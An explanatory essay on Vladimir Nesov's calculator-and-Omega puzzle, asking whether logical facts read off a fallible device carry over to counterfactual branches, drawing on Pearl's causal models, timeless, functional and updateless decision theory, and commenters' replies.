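# Logical and observational knowledge, and whether logical facts stay fixed across counterfactual worlds

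## The unreliable calculator and the question it raises

A logical fact is one that mathematics or computation alone settles, such as whether 7 is odd or what the thousandth digit of pi is. People can learn such a fact by working it out, which gives logical knowledge, or by looking at something that shows the answer, such as a calculator's display, which gives observational knowledge. The difference hardly matters for most purposes, but it matters in decision theory, the study of how someone should choose given their beliefs and desires. Some decision problems involve a counterfactual, a situation in which things went differently than they actually did. To reason about one, a person must decide which facts to carry over from the real situation and which to let change. Arithmetic seems the safest thing to carry over, but it is less clear whether this includes arithmetic that someone has only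 read off a screen.

In January 2011 Vladimir Nesov, who wrote about decision theory on an online forum, posted a short puzzle that turns on exactly this.

### The test and the offer

You are taking a test and have to say whether Q is even, where Q is a formula whose value is a whole number. The formula is too complicated for you to work out, and you have no reason to expect even rather than odd. You have an old calculator that gives the right parity 99% of the time. Its errors are random, so typing in the same formula twice might give different results. You type in Q, the display shows "even", and you write "even" on your sheet, 99% sure that you are right.

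Then Omega appears, a stock character in puzzles of this kind. LessWrong, the forum where Nesov posted, describes Omega as a hypothetical superintelligent being that usually acts as a predictor, and compares it to Laplace's demon, an imagined intellect that knows the laws and full state of the world and can compute everything from them. In Nesov's story, you can trust what Omega tells you. Omega asks you to consider the counterfactual in which, on the same occasion and with the same formula typed in, the display showed "odd". That branch also has a test sheet with the same question, and Omega will write on it whatever answer you now choose. Which answer should you choose?

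Several readers misunderstood the set-up, and Nesov spent much of the comment thread clarifying it. In the "odd" branch, the person taking the test may well want to write "odd", but Omega ignores them, predicts what you would command after seeing "even", and carries that out. In the "even" branch, Omega only has to ask you the question, which Nesov remarked a janitor could do as easily, and your own sheet stays as you left it. The puzzle therefore differs from the much easier question of what you would write if you saw "odd" yourself.

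Omega writes your answer on the sheet in every possible world where the display shows "odd", and you must choose one answer for all of them. The story assumes that you want those sheets to be right, without specifying how much a correct answer is worth to you.

Some would have Omega write "even" because the formula is the same and they have good evidence about it. Others would have Omega write "odd" because the calculator is usually right and showed "odd" in that branch.

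### Where the 99% comes from

Capitalised, Even and Odd stand for what Q's value really is. In quotation marks, the words stand for what a display shows. Before you touch the calculator, Even and Odd each have probability 0.5. These are your prior probabilities, the ones you hold ahead of the evidence. Whichever parity Q has, the display matches it with probability 0.99. Multiplying the two gives a probability for every combination:

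| | Display shows "even" | Display shows "odd" | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q is Even | 0.495 | 0.005 | 0.5 |
| Q is Odd | 0.005 | 0.495 | 0.5 |
| Total | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |

Seeing "even" rules out the column for "odd". That leaves 0.495 and 0.005, which add up to only 0.5, so you divide each by 0.5 to make them add up to 1 again. Bayes' rule is this same division written out (the upright bar means "given"):

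P(Even | "even") = (0.99 × 0.5) / (0.99 × 0.5 + 0.01 × 0.5) = 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99

Updating means replacing earlier probabilities with probabilities conditional on what one has observed. The table is symmetrical, so someone who had seen only "odd" would end up 99% sure of Odd by the same steps.

For a single formula, the table reflects your uncertainty about the formula's parity, not how often things happen. If you typed Q into the calculator a thousand times, about 990 of the displays would be correct and 10 would be wrong. Because Q's parity never changes, you would see either roughly 990 "even" and 10 "odd", or the reverse. A thousand different formulas of the same sort would give you a roughly even split. The table weights the two cases equally because you don't know which of them you are in. Mathematics rules out one of its rows, but you cannot tell which.

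Because the calculator's errors are random, it can display either answer whatever Q is, so the "odd" branch doesn't by itself require anything in mathematics to be different. If the calculator always made the same mistake on the same formula, its display for Q would follow from Q and the machine's design, and a different display on the same occasion would require a different machine or different arithmetic.

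### Worlds, arrows and severed arrows

A possible world is a complete way things could be. It can be as limited as a full specification of a model, including a value for every variable in it, as in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018). The calculator story needs only four variables: the parity of Q, whether the calculator errs, what the display shows and what ends up on the sheet. A branch is all the possible worlds that fit one description. The description "the display shows 'odd'" fits worlds where Q is Odd and the calculator worked, and also worlds where Q is Even and the calculator failed. Whether the "odd" branch really contains worlds of both sorts is part of what people disagree about.

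A causal diagram draws each variable as a point, or node, with an arrow to each variable it directly influences. In the calculator's diagram, one arrow runs from Q to the display and another from the random error to the display. Influence goes only in the direction of the arrows, but evidence can also go the other way. You learn about Q by looking at the display, even though the display doesn't affect Q, and this is how the probability rose from 0.5 to 0.99.

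Suppose somebody pastes a slip of paper reading "odd" over the screen. What you see no longer depends on Q. In the diagram this is severing, which means setting a variable by hand and cutting the arrows into it, so that it no longer carries evidence about its causes. *Causal Models* illustrates this with a gas grill. The knob is on high, so the flame is high and the meat comes out well done. If you set the flame to low by some outside means, the meat comes out rare, but the knob is still on high. A change made this way alters the variable's effects but not its causes. If you thought Even and Odd equally likely before you saw the slip of paper, you should still think so afterwards.

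So observing a value is very different from setting it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation and Manipulability* includes the standard example, a barometer. Low air pressure brings storms and also lowers the barometer's reading. Someone who observes a low reading should expect a storm, but someone who pushes the needle down learns nothing about the weather. The computer scientist Judea Pearl, whose work underlies much of this field, marks the difference in notation. P(storm | low) is the probability of a storm given that the reading is low, and P(storm | do(low)) is its probability given that someone has made the reading low.

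The same contrast appears in ordinary speech. Pearl (2013), in *Structural counterfactuals*, compares two sentences about the assassination of President Kennedy. Most people accept "If Oswald didn't kill Kennedy, someone else did", but few accept "If Oswald hadn't killed Kennedy, someone else would have". On Pearl's account, a listener interprets the first sentence by adding Oswald's innocence to the evidence. Kennedy is still dead, so someone else must have killed him. For the second sentence, the listener changes the model so that Oswald doesn't shoot, then works out what would follow without assuming that Kennedy dies.

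Nesov's wording suggests both kinds of supposing. He asks about a display that showed "odd" instead of "even", just after you typed in the formula, which sounds like a change made at the display with the arrow from Q cut. But he also has Omega act in all the possible worlds where the display shows "odd", which sounds like a plain condition on worlds, with the arrow left in place. Some of the disagreement in the thread seems to come from readers interpreting the wording in these different ways.

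### Whether arithmetic belongs in the diagram

So far Q has played the same part as the air pressure, but the pressure could have been different and the parity of Q could not. LessWrong's *Logical Uncertainty* explains that probability theory typically assumes logical omniscience, meaning perfect knowledge of logic. Anyone who had that would give Even a probability of 0 or 1. Real reasoners don't have it. A sensible person would give a probability of about 0.5 that the googolth digit of pi is odd (a googol is 1 followed by a hundred zeros), although the digit is already fixed. Being unsure of a logical fact because one has not computed or proved it is called logical uncertainty. The 0.5 for Even is a probability of this kind, while the 1% chance of an error is ordinary uncertainty about a physical event.

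In *A problem with Timeless Decision Theory (TDT)*, about a year before Nesov's post, Gary Drescher (2010) discussed with Eliezer Yudkowsky whether a logical fact can sit in a causal diagram next to physical ones. Yudkowsky thought something like this was needed. Suppose two calculators, one on Mars and one on Venus, are working on the same problem. You could observe the complete physical state of each, remain unsure what they will display, and still expect their results to match. Since you already know the physical facts, some other node has to account for the match. Or suppose that two of three error-prone calculators show 17 and the other shows 18. You conclude that the answer is probably 17, as if a "Platonic answer" stood upstream of all three and each had copied it with some chance of error. Yudkowsky was fairly sure that his own mind drew the diagram this way, but unsure whether it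 was correct. He also pointed out that Pearl's system does not include logical uncertainty, so the arrow from Q to the display is a natural extension of the theory of causal diagrams that nobody had worked out.

Drescher's problem shows how such an extension can go wrong. His target was timeless decision theory, Yudkowsky's proposal that you should treat your choice as fixing the result of a computation and everything that logically depends on that result. Drescher imagined a predictor who uses both your choice and a very remote digit of pi to decide whether to put a million dollars in a transparent box. Say the money is there if exactly one of two things is true: you will take only that box, or the digit is zero. You see the money. It follows that the digit is not zero if you take only that box and is zero if you do anything else, so your choice appears to control a digit of pi.

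Neither of them wanted that result. To avoid it, Yudkowsky preferred to treat mathematical knowledge gained by physical observation differently from mathematical knowledge gained by reasoning. You learned of the link between your choice and the digit only by looking at the box, so the box belongs downstream of both. If you suppose that you had chosen otherwise, the contents of the box change and the digit stays the same. Drescher doubted that the distinction would hold. When an automatic theorem prover reports that a conjecture is true, you learn this by looking at a screen, but a mathematical proof produced what is on it. Drescher thought this presumably had to count as mathematical reasoning, and if it does, it is hard to say why other observations should not.

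### What Nesov wanted to know

The calculator puzzle raises the same worry without the boxes and the money. Nesov asked, "Why does observational knowledge work in your own possible worlds, but not in counterfactuals?" He also asked how much of logical knowledge is like observational knowledge, and whether things that people consider logical knowledge can also fail to apply to some counterfactuals. The quoted question presupposes that what you learned from the display fails to apply in the "odd" branch, which not everyone in the thread accepted.

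Nesov thought the exercise itself was easy to solve with an updateless analysis, an approach that goes back to Wei Dai's *Towards a New Decision Theory* (2009). In this approach, you choose the policy that does best by the prior probabilities, whatever you have since observed. You can reach an answer this way without considering what you know about Q after looking at the display, which Nesov saw as a limitation. In an obvious sense, a person who has just read "even" off a calculator more or less knows the result, and he wanted to understand that sense of knowing and why it seems to fail.

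Two questions are easy to confuse here. The first is whether Q has the same parity in the actual and counterfactual branches. In a diagram, this would appear as a shared node, a single variable with the same value in both branches. The second is whether the 99% confidence you got from seeing "even" may guide what Omega writes in the branch where the display showed "odd".

One commenter suggested comparing the puzzle with a less mathematical one, in which a loose coin takes the place of Q. You shake a sealed box with the coin inside, set it down and point a scanner at it. The scanner, which is also right 99% of the time, shows "heads". In another branch, it shows "tails". The coin lies the same way up in both branches if they split after the shaking, but it may not if they split before. Q's parity, unlike the coin's position, was never unsettled, so it is natural to think that the parity must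 be the same in every branch.

Even if Q is the same in both branches, that doesn't settle what you should believe about it. Suppose the branches split after the coin is shaken, so that it shows the same face in both. A scan in this branch still indicates heads while a scan in the other indicates tails, and you have to say which scan should count when you decide what happens in the other branch. Someone who lets Q differ between the branches must instead explain why a display in one branch should be evidence about Q in the other at all.

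## The case for one shared fact in every branch

A formula has only one value. If Q is Even, it would still have been Even had the calculator shown "odd", because the person in that branch typed in the same formula. This is the main argument for holding Q fixed, and it is hard to dispute. It does not by itself settle what to answer Omega, because the same reasoning applies if Q is Odd.

### Why the two branches must agree

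Philosophers usually analyse counterfactuals in terms of possible worlds, following Robert Stalnaker and David Lewis. On their account, "if the display had shown 'odd', Q would have been Even" is true if Q is Even in the closest worlds where the display shows "odd", the ones that differ least from the actual world. Stalnaker assumed a single closest world, while Lewis allowed several. In the standard version, mathematical truths hold in every possible world, so they hold in the closest ones, however you measure closeness.

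You don't know which parity carries over, but you are 99% sure that Q is Even and the calculator worked. In that case, the closest "odd" world is one where Q is still Even and the calculator failed. There is also a 1% chance that Q is Odd and the calculator failed, in which case the closest "odd" world is one where Q is still Odd and the calculator worked. If Omega writes "even", the sheet is right whenever Q is Even, so you should be 99% sure that it is right. If you are certain that Q has the same parity in both worlds, you can't be 99% sure of its parity in one and only 50% sure in the other.

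It follows that you must be 99% sure the calculator failed in the "odd" branch, even though it fails only 1% of the time. People often reason about instruments this way. Suppose a reliable clock shows noon. If it had shown three o'clock, it would have been wrong. Few people would conclude instead that the time would have been three. Lewis called that kind of reasoning, from a changed event back to a changed cause, backtracking, and he thought people ordinarily avoid it when they consider counterfactuals.

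Even someone who is willing to backtrack will have trouble with Q, because no event determines a formula's parity the way shaking the sealed box determines how the coin lies.

*Math is Subjunctively Objective* (Yudkowsky, July 2008), published two and a half years before Nesov's post, discusses a case very close to the calculator puzzle. Yudkowsky imagines that a burst of neutrinos hits his brain and makes him believe that 2 + 3 = 6. He says 2 + 3 would still equal 5, because "you can't change arithmetic by tampering with a calculator", and the same is true of tampering with a brain.

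He imagines an opponent who calls this an illusion because Yudkowsky's undamaged brain is doing the sum while it pictures a damaged one, and so gets 5. Yudkowsky agrees that this explains his belief, but not that it gives him any reason to abandon it. He also uses a brain to count sheep, but if he counts five coming home and neutrinos convince someone else that there are six, no extra sheep appears in the fold. He adds that 2 + 3 comes out the same for sheep, rocks and calculators wherever anyone looks, as though they had something like a common cause. He admits he has no idea where that cause might be.

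The neutrino story supports holding Q fixed, but it makes the choice between the two answers easier than Nesov's puzzle does. Yudkowsky stipulates that neutrinos produced the 6, so the 6 is no evidence about the sum. He also grants that, after the neutrinos, he would insist just as firmly that 2 + 3 = 6 whatever anyone thinks. That symmetry matters little when you can check the sum by counting sheep and rocks. With Q, you and your counterpart in the "odd" branch each have only one display, from the same machine. Your only reason to call your counterpart's display faulty is that it disagrees with yours.

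### The twin network

Pearl's causal models lead to the same 99% by a mechanical procedure. The values of a model's background variables come from outside the model, and they determine the values of its other variables. In the calculator story, the parity of Q and the random error are background variables. Together they determine the display, which shows Q's parity if there is no error and the opposite parity if there is one.

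In the 1990s, Pearl and Alexander Balke devised the twin network for questions about what would have happened. You draw the variables that the model determines twice, once for the actual world and once for the counterfactual world, and connect both copies to a single set of background variables. The two worlds share these background variables because a counterfactual is about the same occasion with something changed. If you ask whether a patient who took a drug and recovered would have recovered without it, you mean that patient, with the same constitution and severity of illness, rather than a new patient from the same population.

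For the calculator, you first enter "even" as the reading on the actual display, which raises the probability of Even to 99%. In the counterfactual copy, you set the display to "odd" and cut its links to Q and to the error. Whether the counterfactual sheet is correct still depends on Q. Evidence from the actual display therefore reaches the counterfactual copy through Q, and "even" has a 99% chance of being the right answer there.

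The procedure assumes that Q is a background variable. If you drew Q twice, as though each branch settled its parity separately, the evidence from the actual display would not reach the counterfactual copy. Pearl's rules allow this. The reason to draw Q only once is that nothing in the story could have made its parity different, so a second Q would have no process to represent.

### Why computations get nodes of their own

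Yudkowsky's *Timeless Decision Theory* (2010) adds a node to Pearl's diagrams for the result of an abstract computation, with arrows from that node to the physical devices that carry out the computation. *Functional Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky and Soares, 2017) keeps this idea in a successor theory, in which you choose as if you were setting the output of the mathematical function that your reasoning follows.

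They compare an agent and its predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe, much like Yudkowsky's earlier pair on Mars and Venus. If both are adding 6288 and 1048 and you see one show 7336, you can be fairly sure the other will too, though neither affects the other.

The shared history of any two calculators on Earth might seem to explain why their answers match. Yudkowsky and Soares also consider two calculators on different sides of the universe, where humans and aliens might have discovered arithmetic independently. In that case, the value of the sum could explain the match, but shared history could not. They say that both machines "subjunctively depend" on the function they compute. They distinguish this from a coincidence, such as a calculator in Paris and another in Tokyo both being pink. Buying a green one for Paris would not have changed the colour of the one in Tokyo.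 They take no position on whether functions and sums exist as objects in their own right.

These nodes matter most to decision theorists when the computation is somebody's decision. Soares and Fallenstein, in *Two Attempts to Formalize Counterpossible Reasoning in Deterministic Settings*, work through a prisoner's dilemma between two identical programs that involve no randomness. Each program gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. An ordinary causal diagram has a separate node for each program's action. You can then change one action while the other program keeps a fixed probability p of cooperating:

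- Cooperating earns 2 × p + 0 × (1 − p) = 2p.
- Defecting earns 3 × p + 1 × (1 − p) = 2p + 1.

Defecting looks better by 1 whatever p is. But identical programs can't act differently, so half of the combinations behind these sums are impossible. Soares and Fallenstein therefore put a single node for the algorithm above both actions. Cooperating is then better, because setting the node to "cooperate" gives each program 2 and setting it to "defect" gives each program 1. They credit Wei Dai and Yudkowsky with independently discovering that one should vary the algorithm's output.

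Where in the diagram you make the change matters. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, the longer version of the same paper, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) accept that if you could rewrite one program after the copying but before the game, you should make it defect. Rewriting one copy leaves the other unchanged. On the severed reading, Nesov's counterfactual resembles this rewriting because it changes one display, which is downstream of Q, so the node for Q keeps its value.

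The diagrams can also represent errors. Soares and Fallenstein describe an opponent that copies the agent's move 80% of the time and otherwise does the opposite. The opponent's action has one arrow coming from the agent's algorithm and another from a source of randomness, just as the calculator's display has one from Q and another from the error.

The distant calculators are good evidence that a single sum explains what all the devices in one world display. They are not direct evidence about two branches, because nobody can compare a display with what it would have shown in another branch. Extending the conclusion to several worlds still requires the argument that arithmetic is necessarily true. Yudkowsky and Soares accept that argument, and write that 6288 and 1048 add up to 7336 in every possible world.

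This is awkward for them, because their theory also requires an agent to suppose that its own decision function gives an output it doesn't in fact give. That is a counterpossible, a conditional whose "if" part could not have been true. They say the main drawback of their theory relative to causal decision theory is the lack of a satisfactory account of counterpossibles, although Kocurek argues that the problem rarely arises for human agents. They also don't know how to work out from observation which things depend on which computations, which they call perhaps the largest open problem in the study of functional decision theory.

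Someone can accept the node for Q without having Omega write "even". A causal decision theorist who sees "even" updates on it. In Yudkowsky and Soares's version of functional decision theory, the agent uses the observation to identify which output of its decision function it is choosing, and doesn't add it to its model as evidence. Such an agent can give Q the same parity in every branch and still favour "odd", as updateless reasoners do.

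### Four answers to lukstafi's question

In the thread under Nesov's puzzle, a commenter called lukstafi asked whether the actual and counterfactual branches should share one node for Q. lukstafi's own suggestion was that this depends on how easy the fact is to compute. Whatever the answer, you also have to decide whether the "odd" on the counterfactual display counts as evidence about Q. Together, the two choices give four probabilities for Q's parity in the "odd" branch:

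| | Counterfactual display severed | Counterfactual display counted as evidence |
|---|---|---|
| One shared Q | 99% Even | 50% Even |
| A separate Q in each branch | 50% Even | 99% Odd |

**Shared Q, display severed.** Only the actual display bears on Q. The calculation is the one you made when you first saw "even":

P(Even) = 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99

Omega should write "even".

If Q is the same in both worlds and you count both calculator displays, you have two readings of Q, one "even" and one "odd". This assumes that their errors are independent. If Q is Even, the actual calculator was right and the counterfactual one was wrong, and if Q is Odd, it was the other way round.

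Even: 0.5 × 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.00495
Odd: 0.5 × 0.01 × 0.99 = 0.00495
P(Even) = 0.00495 / (0.00495 + 0.00495) = 0.5

The readings cancel out, so what Omega writes makes no difference. This calculation needs a separate error variable for each branch. In an ordinary twin network, the branches would share the error as well as Q. Unless you severed one of the displays from its causes, the displays would always match, and an "odd" branch alongside an actual "even" would have probability zero.

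**Separate Q, display severed.** The actual display is evidence about the actual Q only. The counterfactual display is not evidence about anything, since you have set it by hand. The Q in the "odd" branch therefore keeps its prior probability:

P(Even) = 0.5

Again, it makes no difference what Omega writes.

**Separate Q, display counted.** The actual display still has no bearing on the Q in the "odd" branch, but the display there does. The same calculation applies, with Odd in place of Even:

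P(Odd) = 0.495 / 0.5 = 0.99

Omega should write "odd".

The pattern is easier to see in the odds of Even, which start at 1 to 1. If a display bears on Q, "even" multiplies these odds by 99 and "odd" divides them by 99. Sharing Q lets the actual display bear on the Q in the "odd" branch, and severing stops the counterfactual display from doing so. The odds are therefore 99 to 1 with both sharing and severing, 1 to 99 with neither, and 1 to 1 with only one of them.

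The two 50% answers have different reasons behind them, and you could tell them apart by typing Q in again. Suppose the actual display shows "even" a second time. If the branches share one Q and both branches' displays count, there are now two readings of "even" against one of "odd", so the probability of Even in the "odd" branch rises from 50% to 99%. If Q is separate and the display is severed, the probability stays at 50% however many times you type Q in.

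Someone who wants Omega to write "even" therefore has to defend severing the display as well as sharing Q. One argument for severing is that a display you read is evidence about Q, while one you only imagine is not. If Omega told you that somebody else had typed Q into an identical calculator and got "odd", your confidence that Q is Even should drop to 50%, and so should your confidence in the answer on your own sheet. In Nesov's story, though, Omega only asks you to consider a branch where the display showed "odd". Since the errors are random, such a branch exists whether Q is Even or Odd, so hearing about it should not change your mind about Q.

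Yudkowsky gives the example of a psychiatrist who testifies as an expert witness. When the defence pays, the psychiatrist finds the defendant insane regardless of the facts, so the testimony is worthless as evidence. When the judge pays, the psychiatrist gives an honest evaluation, which varies with the defendant's condition and is therefore evidence about it. Severing the counterfactual display treats it like testimony that the defence paid for. That seems right if something interfered with the calculator to produce "odd". It is harder to justify if the calculator ran as usual in the "odd" branch, and Nesov's story mentions no interference.

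All four answers also assume that you apply what you saw on your own display wherever it bears on Q. If you set that evidence aside and count only the display in the "odd" branch, you get 99% Odd, although Q has the same value in every branch. The argument that a formula has one value can't rule this out, because it doesn't address which evidence you should use.

### When two devices run the same computation

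In a diagram with nodes for computations, it is not obvious which devices each node should point to. Soares and Fallenstein asked how a reasoner can recognise that its opponent runs the same algorithm if someone has written the opponent's program in another language or deliberately obscured it. Levinstein and Soares (2020) acknowledge in *Cheating Death in Damascus* that a full version of functional decision theory will need a theory of when algorithms are similar.

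The philosopher William MacAskill (2019), in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, doubts that there is any fact for such a theory to describe. He imagines an ordinary calculator and a foreign one that is identical except that its use of the minus sign is reversed, so it marks positive numbers with a minus sign and leaves negative numbers unmarked. For 2 + 3, it shows −5.

If the minus sign means the same thing in both places, the foreign calculator works out the sum and gives its negative, so the two machines run different algorithms. If people in the foreign land use the sign to mark positive numbers, the algorithms are the same and only the notation differs. MacAskill thinks there are really just two physical processes here, and that whether they run the same algorithm depends on how somebody interprets their outputs. If he is right, there is also no fact about whether a predictor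 who simulates you is running your algorithm, and functional decision theory gives no definite advice.

He expects a theory of computation to make things worse. Under most such theories, a physical process runs an algorithm if its states map onto the algorithm's states in the right way, and a great many mappings are possible. Part of the US economy might happen to map onto your decision procedure. You would then have to imagine a different economy when you imagined deciding differently, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to your choice.

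One commenter replied that the two calculators are "clearly isomorphic", meaning that each one's outputs can be translated into the other's without losing anything. It doesn't matter whether they run "the same" algorithm, just as it doesn't matter if you say "two-box" and your simulation says "deux boites". You and your simulation also differ in weight and power consumption, but you ignore those differences because they are irrelevant to the problem. This reply handles the minus signs quite well, but it helps less with the economy example, where the worry is that too many things are isomorphic to one another. You can choose the relevant mapping only if you already know what depends on what.

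Abram Demski, who defends functional decision theory, commented on MacAskill's draft. He agreed that this is a big challenge for the theory, but said that he also needs a fact about which computations are running for other reasons. He thinks, for example, that whether an organism is suffering depends on the computations taking place in it. Anyone who denies that there are such facts must also give up this view of the mind. Demski also agreed that a successful account must not make the economy depend on your choice, and called this one of the main obstacles to finding such an account. His reply shows that the problem isn't unique to functional decision theory, but doesn't solve the problem.

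The calculator puzzle largely doesn't need a solution. A foreign version of Nesov's calculator could show "odd" for even numbers and "even" for odd ones, and otherwise be just as reliable. If you know about the reversal, a display of "odd" makes you 99% sure that Q is Even. If you think the machine is equally likely to be normal or reversed, the chance of seeing "odd" is 0.5 × 0.01 + 0.5 × 0.99 = 0.5 when Q is Even, and also 0.5 when Q is Odd, so the display gives you no evidence about Q's parity. You need to know how the machine's displays correlate with parity, which you can learn by testing it on formulas you can work out yourself, without settling what it is "really" computing.

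Both branches contain the same machine with the same track record, and arithmetic gives Q one parity whether or not two devices count as running the same algorithm. Yudkowsky and Soares most want to use these nodes to work out whose choices will match your own, and MacAskill's objection is a greater threat to that use.

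## The case for acting on each branch's own evidence

Suppose Omega had explained the arrangement before you used the calculator, and asked what to write on the sheets in worlds where the display shows "odd". You would have said "odd", because the calculator is usually right. Then you see "even". If you hold Q fixed and treat the counterfactual display as unconnected to it, you now want Omega to write "even" on those sheets, and you would overrule your earlier instruction if you could.

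LessWrong's *Updateless Decision Theory* calls this dynamic inconsistency because, given the chance to commit early, you would strictly prefer a different choice from the one you would make in the moment. Your earlier instruction applied only to "odd" worlds, and you gave it knowing that you might see "even" later, so this differs from the usual case in which it is sensible to change your mind after learning something.

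### Choosing a whole policy

Under Wei Dai's theory, you should stick to the instruction. A policy is a rule that gives an action for everything you might observe, and you keep to the policy that does best by your prior probabilities. Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August 2009, according to *Timeline of decision theory*, and the name "updateless" came later.

Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision program. The program receives an input, which stands for everything it remembers and perceives, and must return an output. He treats each possible universe as a larger program that may run the decision program. An output therefore has consequences wherever a universe runs the decision program on that input or contains something that predicts what the decision program would return.

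The program never replaces its prior probabilities with updated ones. It can still ignore a universe if that universe never gives it the input it has received and nothing there depends on its output. Most universes that conflict with your observations meet both conditions, so leaving them out does no harm. The "odd" worlds in Nesov's puzzle meet only the first. You don't see "even" in them, but Omega writes on the sheet whatever you would command after seeing "even".

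In ordinary problems, this method leads to the same choices as updating. Dai gives the example of an urn with five red balls and five white ones. Before each draw, the program outputs a probability that the ball will be red, and its score is higher the more probability it gave to the colour drawn. The rule with the best average score over all possible orders is to output the proportion of the remaining balls that are red. The program therefore starts at 5/10 and moves to 4/9 if the first ball is red, which are the same numbers Bayes' rule gives.

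Your own test sheet works the same way. After you see "even", the worlds where writing "even" is right have a total prior probability of 0.495, and the worlds where writing "odd" is right have a total of 0.005. Updating divides both numbers by 0.5, which can't change which is larger.

### The two policies compared

Both policies put "even" on your own sheet. They differ in what you tell Omega to write in the "odd" worlds:

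| World | Prior probability | Tell Omega "even" | Tell Omega "odd" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q is Even, display shows "even" | 0.495 | right | right |
| Q is Even, display shows "odd" | 0.005 | right | wrong |
| Q is Odd, display shows "even" | 0.005 | wrong | wrong |
| Q is Odd, display shows "odd" | 0.495 | wrong | right |
| Probability that the sheet is right | | 0.5 | 0.99 |

Telling Omega "even" succeeds with probability 0.495 + 0.005 = 0.5. Telling it "odd" succeeds with probability 0.495 + 0.495 = 0.99.

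Across 10,000 different formulas of the same sort, half of them Even, the calculator gets 9,900 right. If every sheet matches its own display, 9,900 sheets are right, compared with only 5,000 if "even" is written on every sheet. The whole difference comes from the 5,000 sheets where the display shows "odd", since 4,950 of those formulas are Odd and only 50 are Even.

Bayes' rule gives the same answer if you apply it to the display in the branch where the sheet is, which makes you 99% sure of Odd. One commenter argued that conditional probabilities are harmless if they come from wherever the decision takes effect, rather than from what you personally encounter. Nesov objected to using the other 99%, the probability of Even that you got from seeing "even", to work out how well a command does in the counterfactual.

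Dai later revised the theory because the first version picks the best output for one input at a time, so its outputs for different inputs can fail to coordinate. In LessWrong's example, someone tosses a coin, shows it to you and offers you $10 or $20, but you get nothing if you would have chosen differently had the coin landed the other way. If you expect that your other self would take $10, you should take $10 too. Under the revised version, you choose both responses together, so you always take $20. The calculator puzzle doesn't need the revision, since Omega ignores what you would want after seeing "odd" and only your response to "even" matters.

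### The same fact, a different belief

Q has one value in each row of the table, so you can also group the rows by parity and hold Q fixed across both branches, as the previous view requires. Telling Omega "even" makes every sheet right if Q is Even and every sheet wrong if Q is Odd. Telling Omega "odd" makes 99% of the sheets right in either case. The "odd" policy therefore averages 99%, while the "even" policy averages 100% and 0%.

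An updateless reasoner can therefore agree that if Q is Even, it would still have been Even had the display shown "odd". But the reasoner refuses to use your 99% confidence in Even to decide what Omega writes in the other branch. That confidence applies to worlds where the display shows "even", and Omega does not write on any sheet in those worlds.

However, refusing this step is not enough to get "odd". If you also cut the causal link from Q to the display in the "odd" branch, you are back at 50%, as one commenter tentatively argued. He contrasted the display with a second formula, R. Q and R are drawn together from pairs of formulas whose values are 90% correlated. Neither formula causes the other, so there is no causal link to cut, and supposing that R had a different value would still tell you something about Q.

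Nesov found Pearl's counterfactuals unenlightening because they stop at explicit definitions. He treated a counterfactual as a logically defined set of possible worlds, such as "the worlds where the display shows 'odd'". Nobody has interfered with the calculator in those worlds, so its display is as reliable as any other. The wording of his puzzle suggests two kinds of supposing, and this treatment matches only one of them.

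### McAllister's two kinds of probability

McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai’s Updateless Decision Theory*, wrote the theory out as formulas. In the revised version, the value of a policy f is

EU(f) = Σ M(f, E) × U(E)

Here E is a list of complete histories, one for each program that might be a world you care about. U(E) is how good that list is. M(f, E) is the probability that those histories would all occur if you followed policy f, and the sum runs over every possible list. You calculate EU for each policy before you receive any input, choose the policy with the highest EU, and then look up what it prescribes for the input you get. Dai called the source of M a "mathematical intuition" and left open how it should work, because nobody had a settled way to handle logical uncertainty.

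Tyrrell McAllister, the commenter who had suggested the coin in the sealed box, also worked through the calculator puzzle in these terms in the thread. He imagined 100 world-programs, with a calculator that is correct in 99 of them and faulty in the other. The 99% is the kind of probability that measures how common a feature is among the worlds.

He took the 50% for Even to be a different kind of probability. On his account, Q is not Even in some of the 100 histories and Odd in others. It is Even in all of them or Odd in all of them, and your mathematical intuition can't tell which. The 50% therefore belongs to a mathematical proposition, and so to the whole list of histories at once. The number of correct sheets comes out as follows:

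| | Tell Omega "even" | Tell Omega "odd" |
|---|---|---|
| Q is Even | 100 | 99 |
| Q is Odd | 0 | 99 |
| Average, at 50% each | 50 | 99 |

This clearly separates fact from belief, since Q has the same value in every world on the list and the answer is still "odd".

The table also shows how much the answer depends on the 50% probability. If you use your updated 99% for Even instead, telling Omega "even" gets 0.99 × 100 + 0.01 × 0 = 99 sheets right on average, the same number as telling it "odd". Even is 99 times as likely as Odd, but there are 99 "odd" sheets to get right if Q is Odd and only one if Q is Even. You would prefer "even" only if you used the updated probability and also ignored how many "odd" sheets there would be.

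Nesov objected to McAllister's setup. He thought world-programs were a bad model for possible worlds, because the theory would work equally well with a single program that ran all the others. In his view the histories are the possible worlds, and some of them can contain false arithmetic, even 2 + 2 = 5. Your observations, the background facts and your actions each pick out a set of histories, and the mathematical intuition gives the probability that a given history is the actual one. The theory then needs only one kind of probability, and a single branch can contain both histories where Q is Even and histories where it is Odd.

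McAllister replied with his best guess at Nesov's version, which has one world-program. The calculator is right with probability 0.99 and shows "even" with probability 0.5, and the two events are independent. The two policies then score 0.5 and 0.99, as in the first table. McAllister regarded the difference between the two versions as a rearrangement of terms. He saw merits in both and hadn't decided which he preferred.

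He seems to be right for the purpose of answering Omega, but the versions still differ on what the "odd" branch is. McAllister's version keeps mathematics the same within any one list of worlds, which is closer to the standard view that mathematical truths are necessary. Nesov's version includes impossible worlds alongside possible ones, but it lets him treat a formula and a coin the same way.

### Counterfactual Proof

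Nesov also suggested a harder variant, which he called "Counterfactual Proof". You have worked out that Q is Even by a method that is wrong once in a trillion times. The other branch has only an old calculator that is wrong once in ten times, and it shows "odd". Omega will fill in the sheet in that branch with whatever you command.

The updateless answer is still "odd". Among the worlds where the old calculator shows "odd", the prior probabilities are:

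Q is Odd: 0.5 × 0.9 = 0.45
Q is Even: 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.05

"Odd" is right in 90% of these worlds. The calculation doesn't use the reliability of your own method, so a better proof wouldn't change the result.

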